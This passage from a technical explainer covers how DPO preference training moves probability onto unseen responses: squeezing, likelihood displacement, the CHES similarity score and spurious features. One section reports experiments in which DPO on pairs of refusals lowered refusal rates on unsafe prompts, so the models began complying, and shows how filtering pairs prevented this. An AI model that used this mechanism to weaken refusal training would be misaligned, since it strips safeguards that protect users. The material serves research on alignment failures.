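| After pushing down token 4 | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| After pushing down token 1 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 |
| After pushing up token 4 | 0.485 | 0.327 | 0.109 | 0.079 |

When a training step pushes down token 4, the rejected token, only the most likely token gains probability. It gains 0.087, of which 0.015 comes from token 4. The other 82% comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the step was not meant to lower. Two more steps of the same size raise the most likely token's probability to 0.87 and cut token 2's to 0.12.

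Lowering the probability of the most likely token raises the probability of every other token. Raising the probability of an unlikely token, as imitation training does, takes probability from the most likely token and flattens the distribution.

For small steps, a simple rule determines which tokens gain. If $l$ is the token that training pushes down, any other token $k$ gains when

$$p_k > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_l$$

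The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. In the example it is 0.457, so the threshold is 0.437 when training pushes down token 4, and only the most likely token's probability exceeds it. When training pushes down token 1, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. If all tokens are equally likely, the threshold is zero and the other tokens gain equally.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, for any starting distribution, the rejected token loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens gains it. They describe three other patterns as trends. Likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it. Squeezing also tends to be stronger when the distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected token is less likely. The threshold explains these last two trends because it rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated and falls as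 $p_l$ increases.

The proof covers a simplified model in which only the last layer changes, and training lowers the probability of the rejected response without raising that of the preferred one. The paper acknowledges that raising the preferred response's probability in the same context would cancel the effect, and that real training combines the two in more complicated ways.

Training also keeps pushing a rejected token down strongly after it becomes unlikely. In imitation training, the update for a token shrinks as its probability approaches one. When the loss pushes a token down, the factor $1-p$ approaches one as the token becomes unlikely, so only the weight $\sigma(-m)$ can weaken the update. This weight falls slowly when $\beta$ is 0.1. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", for which the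 loss is small but the rejected response's part of the gradient can remain disproportionately large.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a complementary explanation based on curvature. Under push-down updates, the gap between the model's predictions and the training target grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. The paper treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms, but the two can occur separately. In the four-token example, a distribution is squeezed without any chosen response losing probability.

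### Squeezing in trained language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in practice by training small open models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 preference pairs each from the Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of responses that never appeared in training, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other questions and random sentences.

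During DPO, nearly all of these log-probabilities fell. Paraphrases of the chosen response fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, so both the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one affected unseen responses. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers measured the probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data).

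This rise shows that the model's next-token distributions became much more concentrated, as squeezing predicts, but not that any particular response gained probability. The most likely token can change between measurements, and each measurement follows the chosen response's words rather than the model's own, so the most likely tokens might not form a sentence when joined together. The distributions sharpened in contexts taken from the chosen response, while the pure push-down acts in contexts from the rejected response, so some of the effect must have spread through shared parameters.

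When the models imitated the chosen responses for longer before DPO, the probabilities of the other responses fell faster once DPO began. This is further evidence of squeezing, because longer imitation makes the distribution more concentrated and the rejected response less likely, and both should strengthen the effect.

Ren and Sutherland also trained a model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This made the rejected responses more likely, so DPO was no longer pushing down improbable text. As predicted, the probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained less probability. When ChatGPT compared answers from this model and the standard one after four epochs of DPO, it preferred this model's in 69% of comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku preferred them in 60%.

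### Long responses and the unseen share

The total probability of unseen responses is less informative for long responses than examples with four outputs suggest. If a model assigns each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion. Two such responses leave 99.99999996% of the probability to unseen ones. Even if training makes the chosen response a thousand times as likely, the model produces it only about once in 5 million samples.

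Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO* that any probability the pair loses shifts to responses outside the dataset. For long responses, this amount is negligible. Even if the probabilities of both responses in the pair fell to zero, the total probability of unseen responses would rise by only 4 in 10 billion.

Modeling each whole response with its own logit also stops being useful at this scale. With both probabilities at 2 in 10 billion, a step of $d = 0.5$ changes every unseen probability by less than one part in a billion. To give the chosen response a probability of one half, training would have to raise its logit by about 22 and lower the rejected response's logit by the same amount. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin would then be 4.5 and the weight on further updates would be about 0.01.

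After an ordinary DPO run, users notice the effect in answers that match no training response word for word. Almost all of that effect, desirable or not, is probability moving among unseen responses. This happens because many responses share contexts and many contexts share parameters.

Small changes in token probabilities multiply over the length of a response. If the probability of each token in a 100-token response rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the response becomes about 12 times as likely. If squeezing raises the leading token's probability from 0.60 to 0.687 at every position, the response made entirely of leading tokens becomes about 700,000 times as likely, while most others become less likely. The total probability of unseen responses hardly changes, but the model writes noticeably different text and may lose some variety.

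Researchers can measure how probability moves among unseen responses by sampling from the trained model and comparing each sample's probability before and after training. They can also track selected responses throughout training, but the result then depends on which ones they select.

### Does the probability go to the most likely response?

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, analyse whole responses without assuming separate logits. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to the model's parameters. To a first approximation, one DPO step on a pair changes the log-probability of any response $y$ by

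$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx d\; g(y) \cdot \big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$$

For the chosen response, this equals $d$ times $\lVert g(y_w) \rVert^2 - g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)$. The chosen response therefore loses probability when the dot product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. Their Theorem 2 states that, in this case, the rejected response can't gain probability and the lost probability goes mainly to $y^*$, the most likely response.

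The claim about the rejected response is correct, but its published proof has a gap. The proof relies on an inequality: the change in the chosen response's probability is never less than the change in the rejected one's. This can fail when the product of the two responses' gradients is positive, which it must be for the chosen response's probability to fall. A small step increases the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, but not necessarily the difference between them.

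The inner product of $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$ can exceed $\lVert g(y_w) \rVert^2$ only if $g(y_l)$ is the longer gradient. In that case, the product is smaller than $\lVert g(y_l) \rVert^2$, so the probability of the rejected response falls.

The claim about $y^*$ mostly restates an assumption. The proof assumes that every response except $y^*$ and the pair has a gradient unlike those of the pair and almost no probability, so the changes in the probabilities of these other responses are negligible. That leaves only $y^*$ to receive the probability that the pair loses. The assumption may suit a question with a few short answers, but when responses are long, the ones the proof neglects hold nearly all the probability.

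A second part of the theorem covers cases where the rejected response's probability falls, but its formula for $y^*$ contains an error. It uses the squared length of $g(y^*)$ instead of the inner product of $g(y^*)$ and $g(y_w)$, which treats $y^*$ as if it were the chosen response. With the correct product, even a $y^*$ with a high starting probability gains probability only if its gradient has a larger inner product with the chosen response's gradient than with the rejected one's.

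Jian and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They used the five most likely correct answers as chosen responses and five incorrect answers as rejected ones, leaving $y^*$, the starting model's most likely answer, out of both sets. During DPO, the correct answers became more likely on average and the incorrect ones less likely. The probability of $y^*$ also rose.

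The experiment shows that a response outside the pairs can gain probability without likelihood displacement, since the chosen responses gained too. The researchers tracked no other unseen responses, so the experiment doesn't test whether $y^*$ gained because it was the most likely response. $y^*$ could equally have gained because it resembled the chosen responses. The researchers also don't state whether $y^*$ was correct, so its gain may or may not have been harmful.

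### Dispersion among unseen responses

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe a "dispersion effect on unseen responses", in which chosen and rejected responses both become less likely as DPO continues, and responses outside the dataset become more likely. They attribute this to an earlier sharp drop in the rejected response's probability, after which training loses its ability to raise the probability of the chosen response.

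Their explanation uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The ratio of the rejected response's derivative to the chosen one's is $-\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, whose magnitude grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Cho and colleagues make a similar argument from the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ in the derivative.

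Training changes a model's parameters, which determine the logits and, through them, the probabilities. Multiplying the loss's derivative with respect to each response's probability by that probability gives the derivative with respect to its log-probability. This is $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the chosen response and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one, so the two are equal in size and opposite in sign. Both shrink in size as the margin $m$ grows. An exploding derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability therefore doesn't mean that the push on that response is exploding or that it outweighs the push on the chosen one.

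The same calculation shows that DPO's gradients are balanced with respect to its implicit rewards. This weakens the contrast that Yan and colleagues draw between DPO and reward models, whose gradients they describe as balanced. The two differ because a reward model has no softmax connecting its scores for different responses.

Their toy experiment does show unseen responses gaining probability. A small network assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four responses serve as chosen, four as rejected, and two appear in no pair. The chosen and rejected responses start at a probability of 0.12 each, which leaves about 0.04 for the two unseen ones combined. Early in training, the chosen responses gain probability and the rejected ones lose it. Later, the chosen responses lose probability too, and the unseen ones gain it.

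If every prompt and response had its own logit, a prompt's chosen response would gain probability at every step, so the later fall in its probability must come from the network's shared weights. Yan and colleagues write that the probability disperses "randomly", but an average over two unseen responses can't show whether it spreads evenly or goes to one of them. Under squeezing, the response that is already most likely should gain probability and the others should lose it.

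They also varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 to represent responses sampled from the model and 0.02 for responses from elsewhere. Dispersion was smallest when both kinds of response started at 0.12, and the probability of the best response then peaked at about 0.6. They caution that the toy model exaggerates these effects because it trains on the same pairs many times, whereas a typical DPO run goes through its data once.

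The main experiments on large models measured answer quality rather than the probability of unseen responses. On mathematics problems, a 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model earned full marks on 32.2% of answers before DPO. This rose to 37.1% when both responses in each training pair came from the model itself and fell to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. The 33-billion-parameter version improved with both kinds of data, from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own responses and to 46.6% with responses from elsewhere. The starting probability of the responses had a less consistent effect in these models than in the toy model.

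### Measurements from Gradient-Gated DPO

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured several kinds of text before and after DPO, using probe responses like those of Ren and Sutherland. They trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH for five or six epochs. The average changes in log-probability were:

| Text | Change |
|---|---|
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
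| Likeliest tokens | +5.85 |
| Unrelated text | −27.55 |

The gap between the chosen and rejected responses widened by 14.45, while the two fell by 19.1 on average. If two long responses had separate logits, the same widening would have raised the chosen one and lowered the rejected one by almost equal amounts, about 7.2 each. Most of the change in both responses therefore came from shared parameters.

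The log-probability of unrelated text (answers to other prompts, unrelated sentences and scrambled words) fell even more than that of the rejected responses that training targeted. Mouiche and Bahi describe this fall as suppression of the rest of the distribution, but these probes don't represent everything the model might plausibly write. A scrambled sentence whose log-probability falls from −400 to −427 frees no measurable probability for other responses. Since unseen responses hold nearly all the probability before and after training, other unseen responses must have become more likely, but the probes included too few of them to identify which.

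To test whether pushing down unlikely responses causes the fall, Mouiche and Bahi weakened that push. They used a gate, a factor between zero and one, to shrink the rejected response's part of the loss when that response's tokens are already improbable. With a gate based on the average token probability, the chosen responses rose by 1.17 and unrelated text fell by only 1.42.

This is stronger evidence than the original measurements because the intervention targets the proposed cause. But the gate also reduced the gain in the margin from 14.45 to 8.48, so some of the improvement may reflect a smaller total change. Part of the effect also comes from the chosen response, which receives a stronger push for longer because the gated margin grows more slowly.

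Mouiche and Bahi's results conflict with Ren and Sutherland's on one point. When Mouiche and Bahi trained the model to imitate the rejected responses before DPO, unrelated text fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, but the chosen responses still fell by 12.20. Making rejected responses more likely before DPO can weaken squeezing without preventing likelihood displacement.

The size of the fall also depends heavily on the model and the data:

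| Model | Dataset | Change in chosen responses under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Anthropic-HH | −11.90 |
| Pythia-410M | UltraFeedback | −7.33 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Anthropic-HH | −6.24 |
| LLaMA-7B | Anthropic-HH | −0.06 |
| LLaMA-7B | UltraFeedback | +1.13 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models differ by more than six log units on the same dataset, so size alone doesn't explain the variation. The paper also gives two different baselines for Pythia-410M, −11.90 and, in a later test of the gate's settings, −4.84. It describes the training budget as the same in both cases and doesn't explain the difference. The effect has the same direction in both, but its size is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

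### Push-downs in reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same analysis to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model answers each problem several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Because the model samples these answers itself, training usually pushes down tokens that were already likely, which spreads their probability over many alternatives. A wrong answer can still contain unlikely tokens, and pushing those down can squeeze the distribution. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO, where the effective step size differs between tokens and the training responses change at every iteration. It also derives a score for each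 token's influence that can identify harmful tokens before an update. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) tracks how probability moves among the most likely candidates at each position. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is that researchers had often relied on, can hide these shifts because it averages over the whole vocabulary.

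## Which unseen responses gain: the role of shared representations

When every response has its own logit, no unseen response gains probability relative to another. In a real network, the logits of all tokens depend on the same vector. A training step that moves this vector changes the probability of each unseen response by a different factor, and the geometry of the model's representations determines which ones gain.

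### The dot-product equation

The last layer of a language model represents each context by a vector $h$ (its hidden embedding) and each token $k$ by an output vector $v_k$ (its unembedding). The token's logit is their dot product, $z_k = v_k \cdot h$.

If the chosen and rejected responses are one token long, they follow the same context, and the margin is $\beta\,(v_w - v_l)\cdot h$ plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to $h$ is $\beta\,(v_w - v_l)$. If training can move $h$ freely, one step therefore gives

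$$\Delta h = d\,(v_w - v_l), \qquad \Delta z_k = d\;\, v_k \cdot (v_w - v_l)$$

with $d = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ as before. The second formula holds for every token in the vocabulary, including those in no training pair. An unseen token's logit rises if its vector has a larger dot product with the chosen token's vector than with the rejected token's. How likely the token was before the step makes no difference to this change, whereas in the squeezing effect the likeliest tokens gain most.

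The same equation holds for matrix factorization trained with BPR. Let $a_u$ be the user's vector and $b_i$ an item's vector, so that the score is $\hat{x}_{ui} = a_u \cdot b_i$. A step on the triple $(u,i,j)$ moves the user's vector toward $b_i$ and away from $b_j$, which changes the user's score for any item $k$ by

$$\Delta \hat{x}_{uk} = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\;\, b_k \cdot (b_i - b_j)$$

Item $k$ can be one that training never sampled for this user. BPR's penalty on large parameters also shrinks the user's vector slightly, but this shrinks all the user's scores by the same percentage, so their order does not change.

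For language models, the equation is an approximation. Training changes $h$ only indirectly, through the weights of the earlier layers that compute it, so $h$ may not move exactly along $v_w - v_l$. Treating $h$ as directly trainable is a common simplification called the unconstrained features model.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Suppose a model can answer a question with one of three tokens, whose output vectors stay fixed:

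- "No": $(-1,\ 0.2)$
- "Never": $(-1.2,\ -0.6)$
- "Yes": $(1,\ 0.3)$

The first coordinate roughly encodes agreement. If "No" is the chosen response and "Never" the rejected one, the difference between their vectors is $(0.2,\ 0.8)$. The dot products with this difference are $-0.04$ for "No", $-0.72$ for "Never" and $+0.44$ for "Yes". The margin improves because the logit of "Never" falls much faster than that of "No", but the logit of "No" still falls, and "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, gains the most.

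The first coordinates of the two negative answers nearly cancel in the difference. "Never" is slightly more negative than "No", so what remains points slightly toward agreement.

The table shows the probabilities if the context vector starts at $(-1,\ 1)$. The total step is the sum of $d$ over all training steps so far.

| Total step | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
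| 0 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.05 | below 0.01 | 0.95 |

The probability of "No" rises at first, even though its logit falls, because "No" picks up some of the probability that "Never" loses. Once "Never" has little probability left, "No" declines too. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls throughout, from 0.69 to 0.41, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the model's answer changing from "No" to "Yes".

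In this example, the chosen token's logit falls because $v_w \cdot v_l$ (1.08) is larger than $\lVert v_w \rVert^2$ (1.04). Jian and colleagues derived the same condition for whole responses, using gradients where this example uses output vectors. The example has only one context, so a vector shared by all the tokens in that context is enough to cause displacement, even without parameters shared across contexts.

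Training the output vectors as well works against displacement. A step adds $d\,h$ to the chosen token's vector and subtracts it from the rejected token's. This raises the chosen token's logit by $d\lVert h \rVert^2$, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount and does not affect the logits of unseen tokens. In the example, $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is 2, so the two effects together would change the chosen, rejected and unseen tokens' logits in proportion to 1.96, −2.72 and 0.44 on the first step, and "No" would gain most. Whether a chosen response loses probability therefore depends on the relative sizes of the two effects, which only experiments on real models can determine.

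### Experiments with one-token answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, ran this kind of experiment on three language models. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees. After training each model for one epoch to imitate the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during each run. The averages for representative pairs were:

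| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | a variant of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | none notable |
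| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens.

Other researchers had attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples, long responses or the imitation stage. But the chosen token lost probability even when training used a single prompt with one-token answers, so many examples and long responses are not necessary causes. It also lost probability in models that had skipped the imitation stage, and when IPO replaced DPO.

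The chosen tokens started with probabilities between 0.65 and 0.99, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and the figures record the low point of each run rather than its end. The dot-product equation, unlike these two facts, explains why tokens of a different meaning gained only when the chosen and rejected tokens resembled each other. Razin and colleagues prove that the equation gives the change in log-probability of any third token, up to a term that is the same for all third tokens, even when the output vectors are also trained. They also found that the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors often has a large component perpendicular to the chosen vector. Tokens that align with this component can gain without resembling the chosen token.

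### Benign and harmful displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The equation can produce both. In the three-token example, preferring "Yes" to "No" gives a difference of $(2,\ 0.1)$, and the logits change in proportion to 2.03 for "Yes", −1.98 for "No" and −2.46 for "Never". If "Yes" with a leading space is added as a fourth token, with the vector $(1.2,\ 0.3)$, its logit changes in proportion to 2.43. This is more than the chosen token's, so the new token will eventually have most of the probability. The displacement is benign because the user sees the same answer.

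*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with longer responses. After one DPO step on one pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected response became less likely and unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although no pair contained it. Most developers would want this, since they hope the model will learn to prefer good answers in general and not one exact string.

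The same paper states a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the data. The formula for the change in a response's implicit reward depends only on that response's own gradient and omits the dot products with other responses' gradients. In the paper's experiment, the similar response gained because of these missing terms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that correlations in meaning can make the theorem's predictions wrong. When they took one step on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less likely.

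### Longer responses and the CHES score

In longer responses, the contexts differ once the responses diverge, but an update in one context can still affect the other through the output vectors. Suppose training pushes down the token "the" in a context with vector $h'$. This subtracts a multiple of $h'$ from the output vector of "the". In another context with vector $h$, the logit of "the" then falls in proportion to $h \cdot h'$. If the rejected and chosen responses have similar context vectors, pushing down one response also pushes down the other.

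Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the context vectors at every position in the chosen response and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how strongly training against the rejected response also lowers the chosen response's probability, and the second measures how strongly training on the chosen response raises it. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. The exact theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive in practice and set them all to one.

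To test the CHES score, they used it to rank the pairs in a preference dataset, took groups of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest score to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking by CHES matched the ranking by likelihood displacement perfectly in every model. DPO raised the probability of chosen responses in the low-scoring groups and greatly lowered it in the high-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the dot product of their final context vectors, did not predict displacement.

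The CHES score partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between context vectors were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If every context had the same unit vector, CHES would equal $T_w(T_l - T_w)$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 5,000, and swapping the two would give −7,500. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Some of the score's success may therefore reflect length rather than similarity in meaning, and Razin and colleagues corrected for length before using the score to filter data.

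### How training on refusals reduced refusals

They then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. For each unsafe prompt, taken from SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from Gemma-2B-IT and two from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both models already refused most such requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. If only one response in a pair was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs.

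Gemma's refusal rate on the unsafe training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never" because most of what the two responses share, including the refusal, cancels in the difference. The probability of the preferred refusals fell, and the models began to comply with some prompts for which they had originally given two refusals. The compliant answers were unseen responses for those prompts, so this is a clear case of harmful displacement. The pairs were on-policy at the start, so sampling responses from the model does not by itself prevent the problem.

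Filtering the training pairs by CHES score prevented the fall in refusal rates. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, and DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with larger shares refusal rates dropped again. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than the 5% filter did.

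Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer generally had lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. A simpler filter that used the judge's existing labels to keep only mixed pairs might therefore have removed many of the same examples. The same-type pairs were harmful, because training on two-refusal pairs alone reduced refusals, as did training on pairs of two compliant answers.

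### Later evidence on displacement and CHES filtering

These results come from models released in 2024, with at most 8 billion parameters. Pipano and colleagues later reproduced likelihood displacement in a Llama model trained on summaries and in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. In one test, DPO steadily lowered the probabilities of all ten chosen responses they tracked. The evidence from the refusal experiment still seems to come only from the two original models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists similarity between responses as one of several proposed explanations for displacement, alongside the squeezing effect, limited capacity and the starting model, and notes that researchers have measured similarity in different ways.

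Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that CHES filtering lowered general answer quality. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The trained model won 16.8% of comparisons after DPO on all pairs, 13.9% when the filter kept 90% of the pairs, and 11.9% when it kept half. Computing the CHES scores took 50 minutes on eight processors, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

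No run removed the same share of pairs at random, so some of the decline may come from having less data. But the result fits a remark by Razin and colleagues that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction following. If so, a filter that targets displacement discards useful pairs to prevent a harmless effect. The filter is more useful for refusals, where the alternatives to the chosen response include dangerous ones.

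A finding by Pang and colleagues also complicates the idea that "difficult" pairs cause displacement because their responses are alike. They call a pair difficult when its two responses have similar quality ratings. In their data, the responses in such pairs tended to be further apart, not closer, in a separate model's embeddings. They suspect a problem with the embedding model. Another possibility is that two answers can be equally good for different reasons, in which case a small difference in rating is a poor substitute for a measure of representations such as CHES.

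### Strings that repeat one token

The equation also applies to whole responses in a bag-of-words model, a very simple language model that draws every token independently from one softmax. Fisch and colleagues use such a model to show that the probability can go to strings repeating the token that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

The reason is short. Let $c_k(y)$ be the number of times token $k$ occurs in response $y$. If both responses have the same length, the log-ratio of their probabilities is the sum of $(c_k(y_w) - c_k(y_l))\,z_k$ over all tokens, so each step changes the logit of token $k$ by

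$$\Delta z_k = d\,\big(c_k(y_w) - c_k(y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response is "very very good film" and the rejected one is "a bad dull film". Subtracting each word's count in the rejected response from its count in the chosen one gives 2 for "very", 1 for "good", 0 for "film", and −1 for "a", "bad" and "dull". The logit of "very" grows fastest, so its probability approaches one and the model eventually generates "very very very very".

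If all six words start out equally likely, the chosen response begins with a probability of 0.0008. This rises to 0.007 after a total step of 1 but falls to 0.0001 by a total step of 3, when the probability of "very very very very" is 0.81. The margin grows throughout. Each response's count vector serves as its output vector here, and the repeated string gains most because its dot product with the difference is 8, compared with 5 for the chosen response.

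The example shows why DPO tends to exaggerate whatever most distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, beyond the level found in the chosen responses. Real models trained with DPO won't necessarily repeat a single word, because a transformer takes context into account and can learn to write "very" twice and then stop.

### Too few parameters to set every response

The examples so far follow gradient descent step by step. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that shared parameters can harm unseen responses even if training has unlimited labels and finds the exact minimum of the loss.

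DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent many sets of implicit rewards. When the true rewards are among these, statisticians call the estimator misspecified, and DPO finds the closest rewards that the model can represent. The number of comparisons for each pair determines what counts as close, so DPO fits frequently compared responses well at the expense of the others.

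Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, which sets the logits to $\theta$ for A, $-\theta$ for B and 0 for C. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A and C. Labellers tend to prefer A, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes A more likely and B, the best response, less likely.

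The paper's proof covers large values of $\beta$. The table uses $\beta = 1$, which makes the changes easier to see, and shows the limiting case in which every comparison is of the same pair.

| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing A with C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, comparing A with B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
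| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

Every label in the second row is consistent with the true rewards, but training still makes the model worse. RLHF with the same single parameter avoids this if the reward model scores B correctly, because its objective also includes B's reward.

The failure persists even if the data contain a few comparisons of the other pairs, as long as comparisons of A and C vastly outnumber them. These few comparisons connect the comparison graph, which would be enough to determine all the probabilities if each response had its own parameter. Gopalan and colleagues also distinguish their example from likelihood displacement, because B's probability falls while that of A, which labellers would rank below B, rises instead of falling too.

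One parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction. A model with billions of parameters can fit almost any set of training pairs, so misspecification should matter most for responses that the pairs don't cover. Results on real models are consistent with this. Gopalan and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a collection of comparisons between good and bad responses, to test whether models scored the good response higher. DPO on part of the collection improved accuracy on the rest by 55% to 77% relative to the starting model. DPO on UltraFeedback instead improved accuracy by only about 14% for two Llama models and reduced it by 8% for Qwen3-0.6B. Ordinary differences between the two datasets also contribute to this gap, so it can't isolate the effect of limited capacity.

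### Spurious features

Many features of a response have nothing to do with its quality but still differ, on average, between chosen and rejected responses. Length is the best-known example. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a model learns to rely on such features and what happens when they stop being informative.

In a linear model, each response has a feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a logit $\theta \cdot \phi(y)$. One DPO step on a pair then changes the logit of any response by $d\,\phi(y)\cdot(\phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l))$, which is the same dot-product equation as before. Early in training, all pairs have about equal weight, so the parameters move along the average difference between the features of chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen responses are longer on average, the first step raises the logit of every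 long unseen response, whatever its content.

To find out whether this reliance lasts, Moya and colleagues solve for the point where training settles, assuming that margins stay small. With one causal feature, which determines quality, and one spurious feature, the weight on the spurious one is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences in the two features between chosen and rejected responses, $\rho$ is the average product of these differences, and both features are scaled so that their squared differences average 1. The spurious feature can gain weight because it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses ($\mu_s$), which the paper calls mean spurious bias, or because it is correlated with the causal feature ($\rho\,\mu_c$), which the paper calls correlation leakage. Collecting more pairs of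 the same kind doesn't help, because it leaves $\mu_s$, $\mu_c$ and $\rho$ unchanged.

The paper concludes that either mechanism generally gives the spurious feature some weight, but there is an exception when margins are small and labels follow a Bradley-Terry model that depends only on the causal feature. In that case $\mu_s$ equals $\rho\,\mu_c$, so the two terms cancel and $\theta_s$ is zero, however strong the correlation. A spurious feature keeps its weight only if it helps predict the label beyond what the causal feature already predicts. This can happen because labellers favour long answers or because the model represents quality imperfectly, both of which are plausible for language models.

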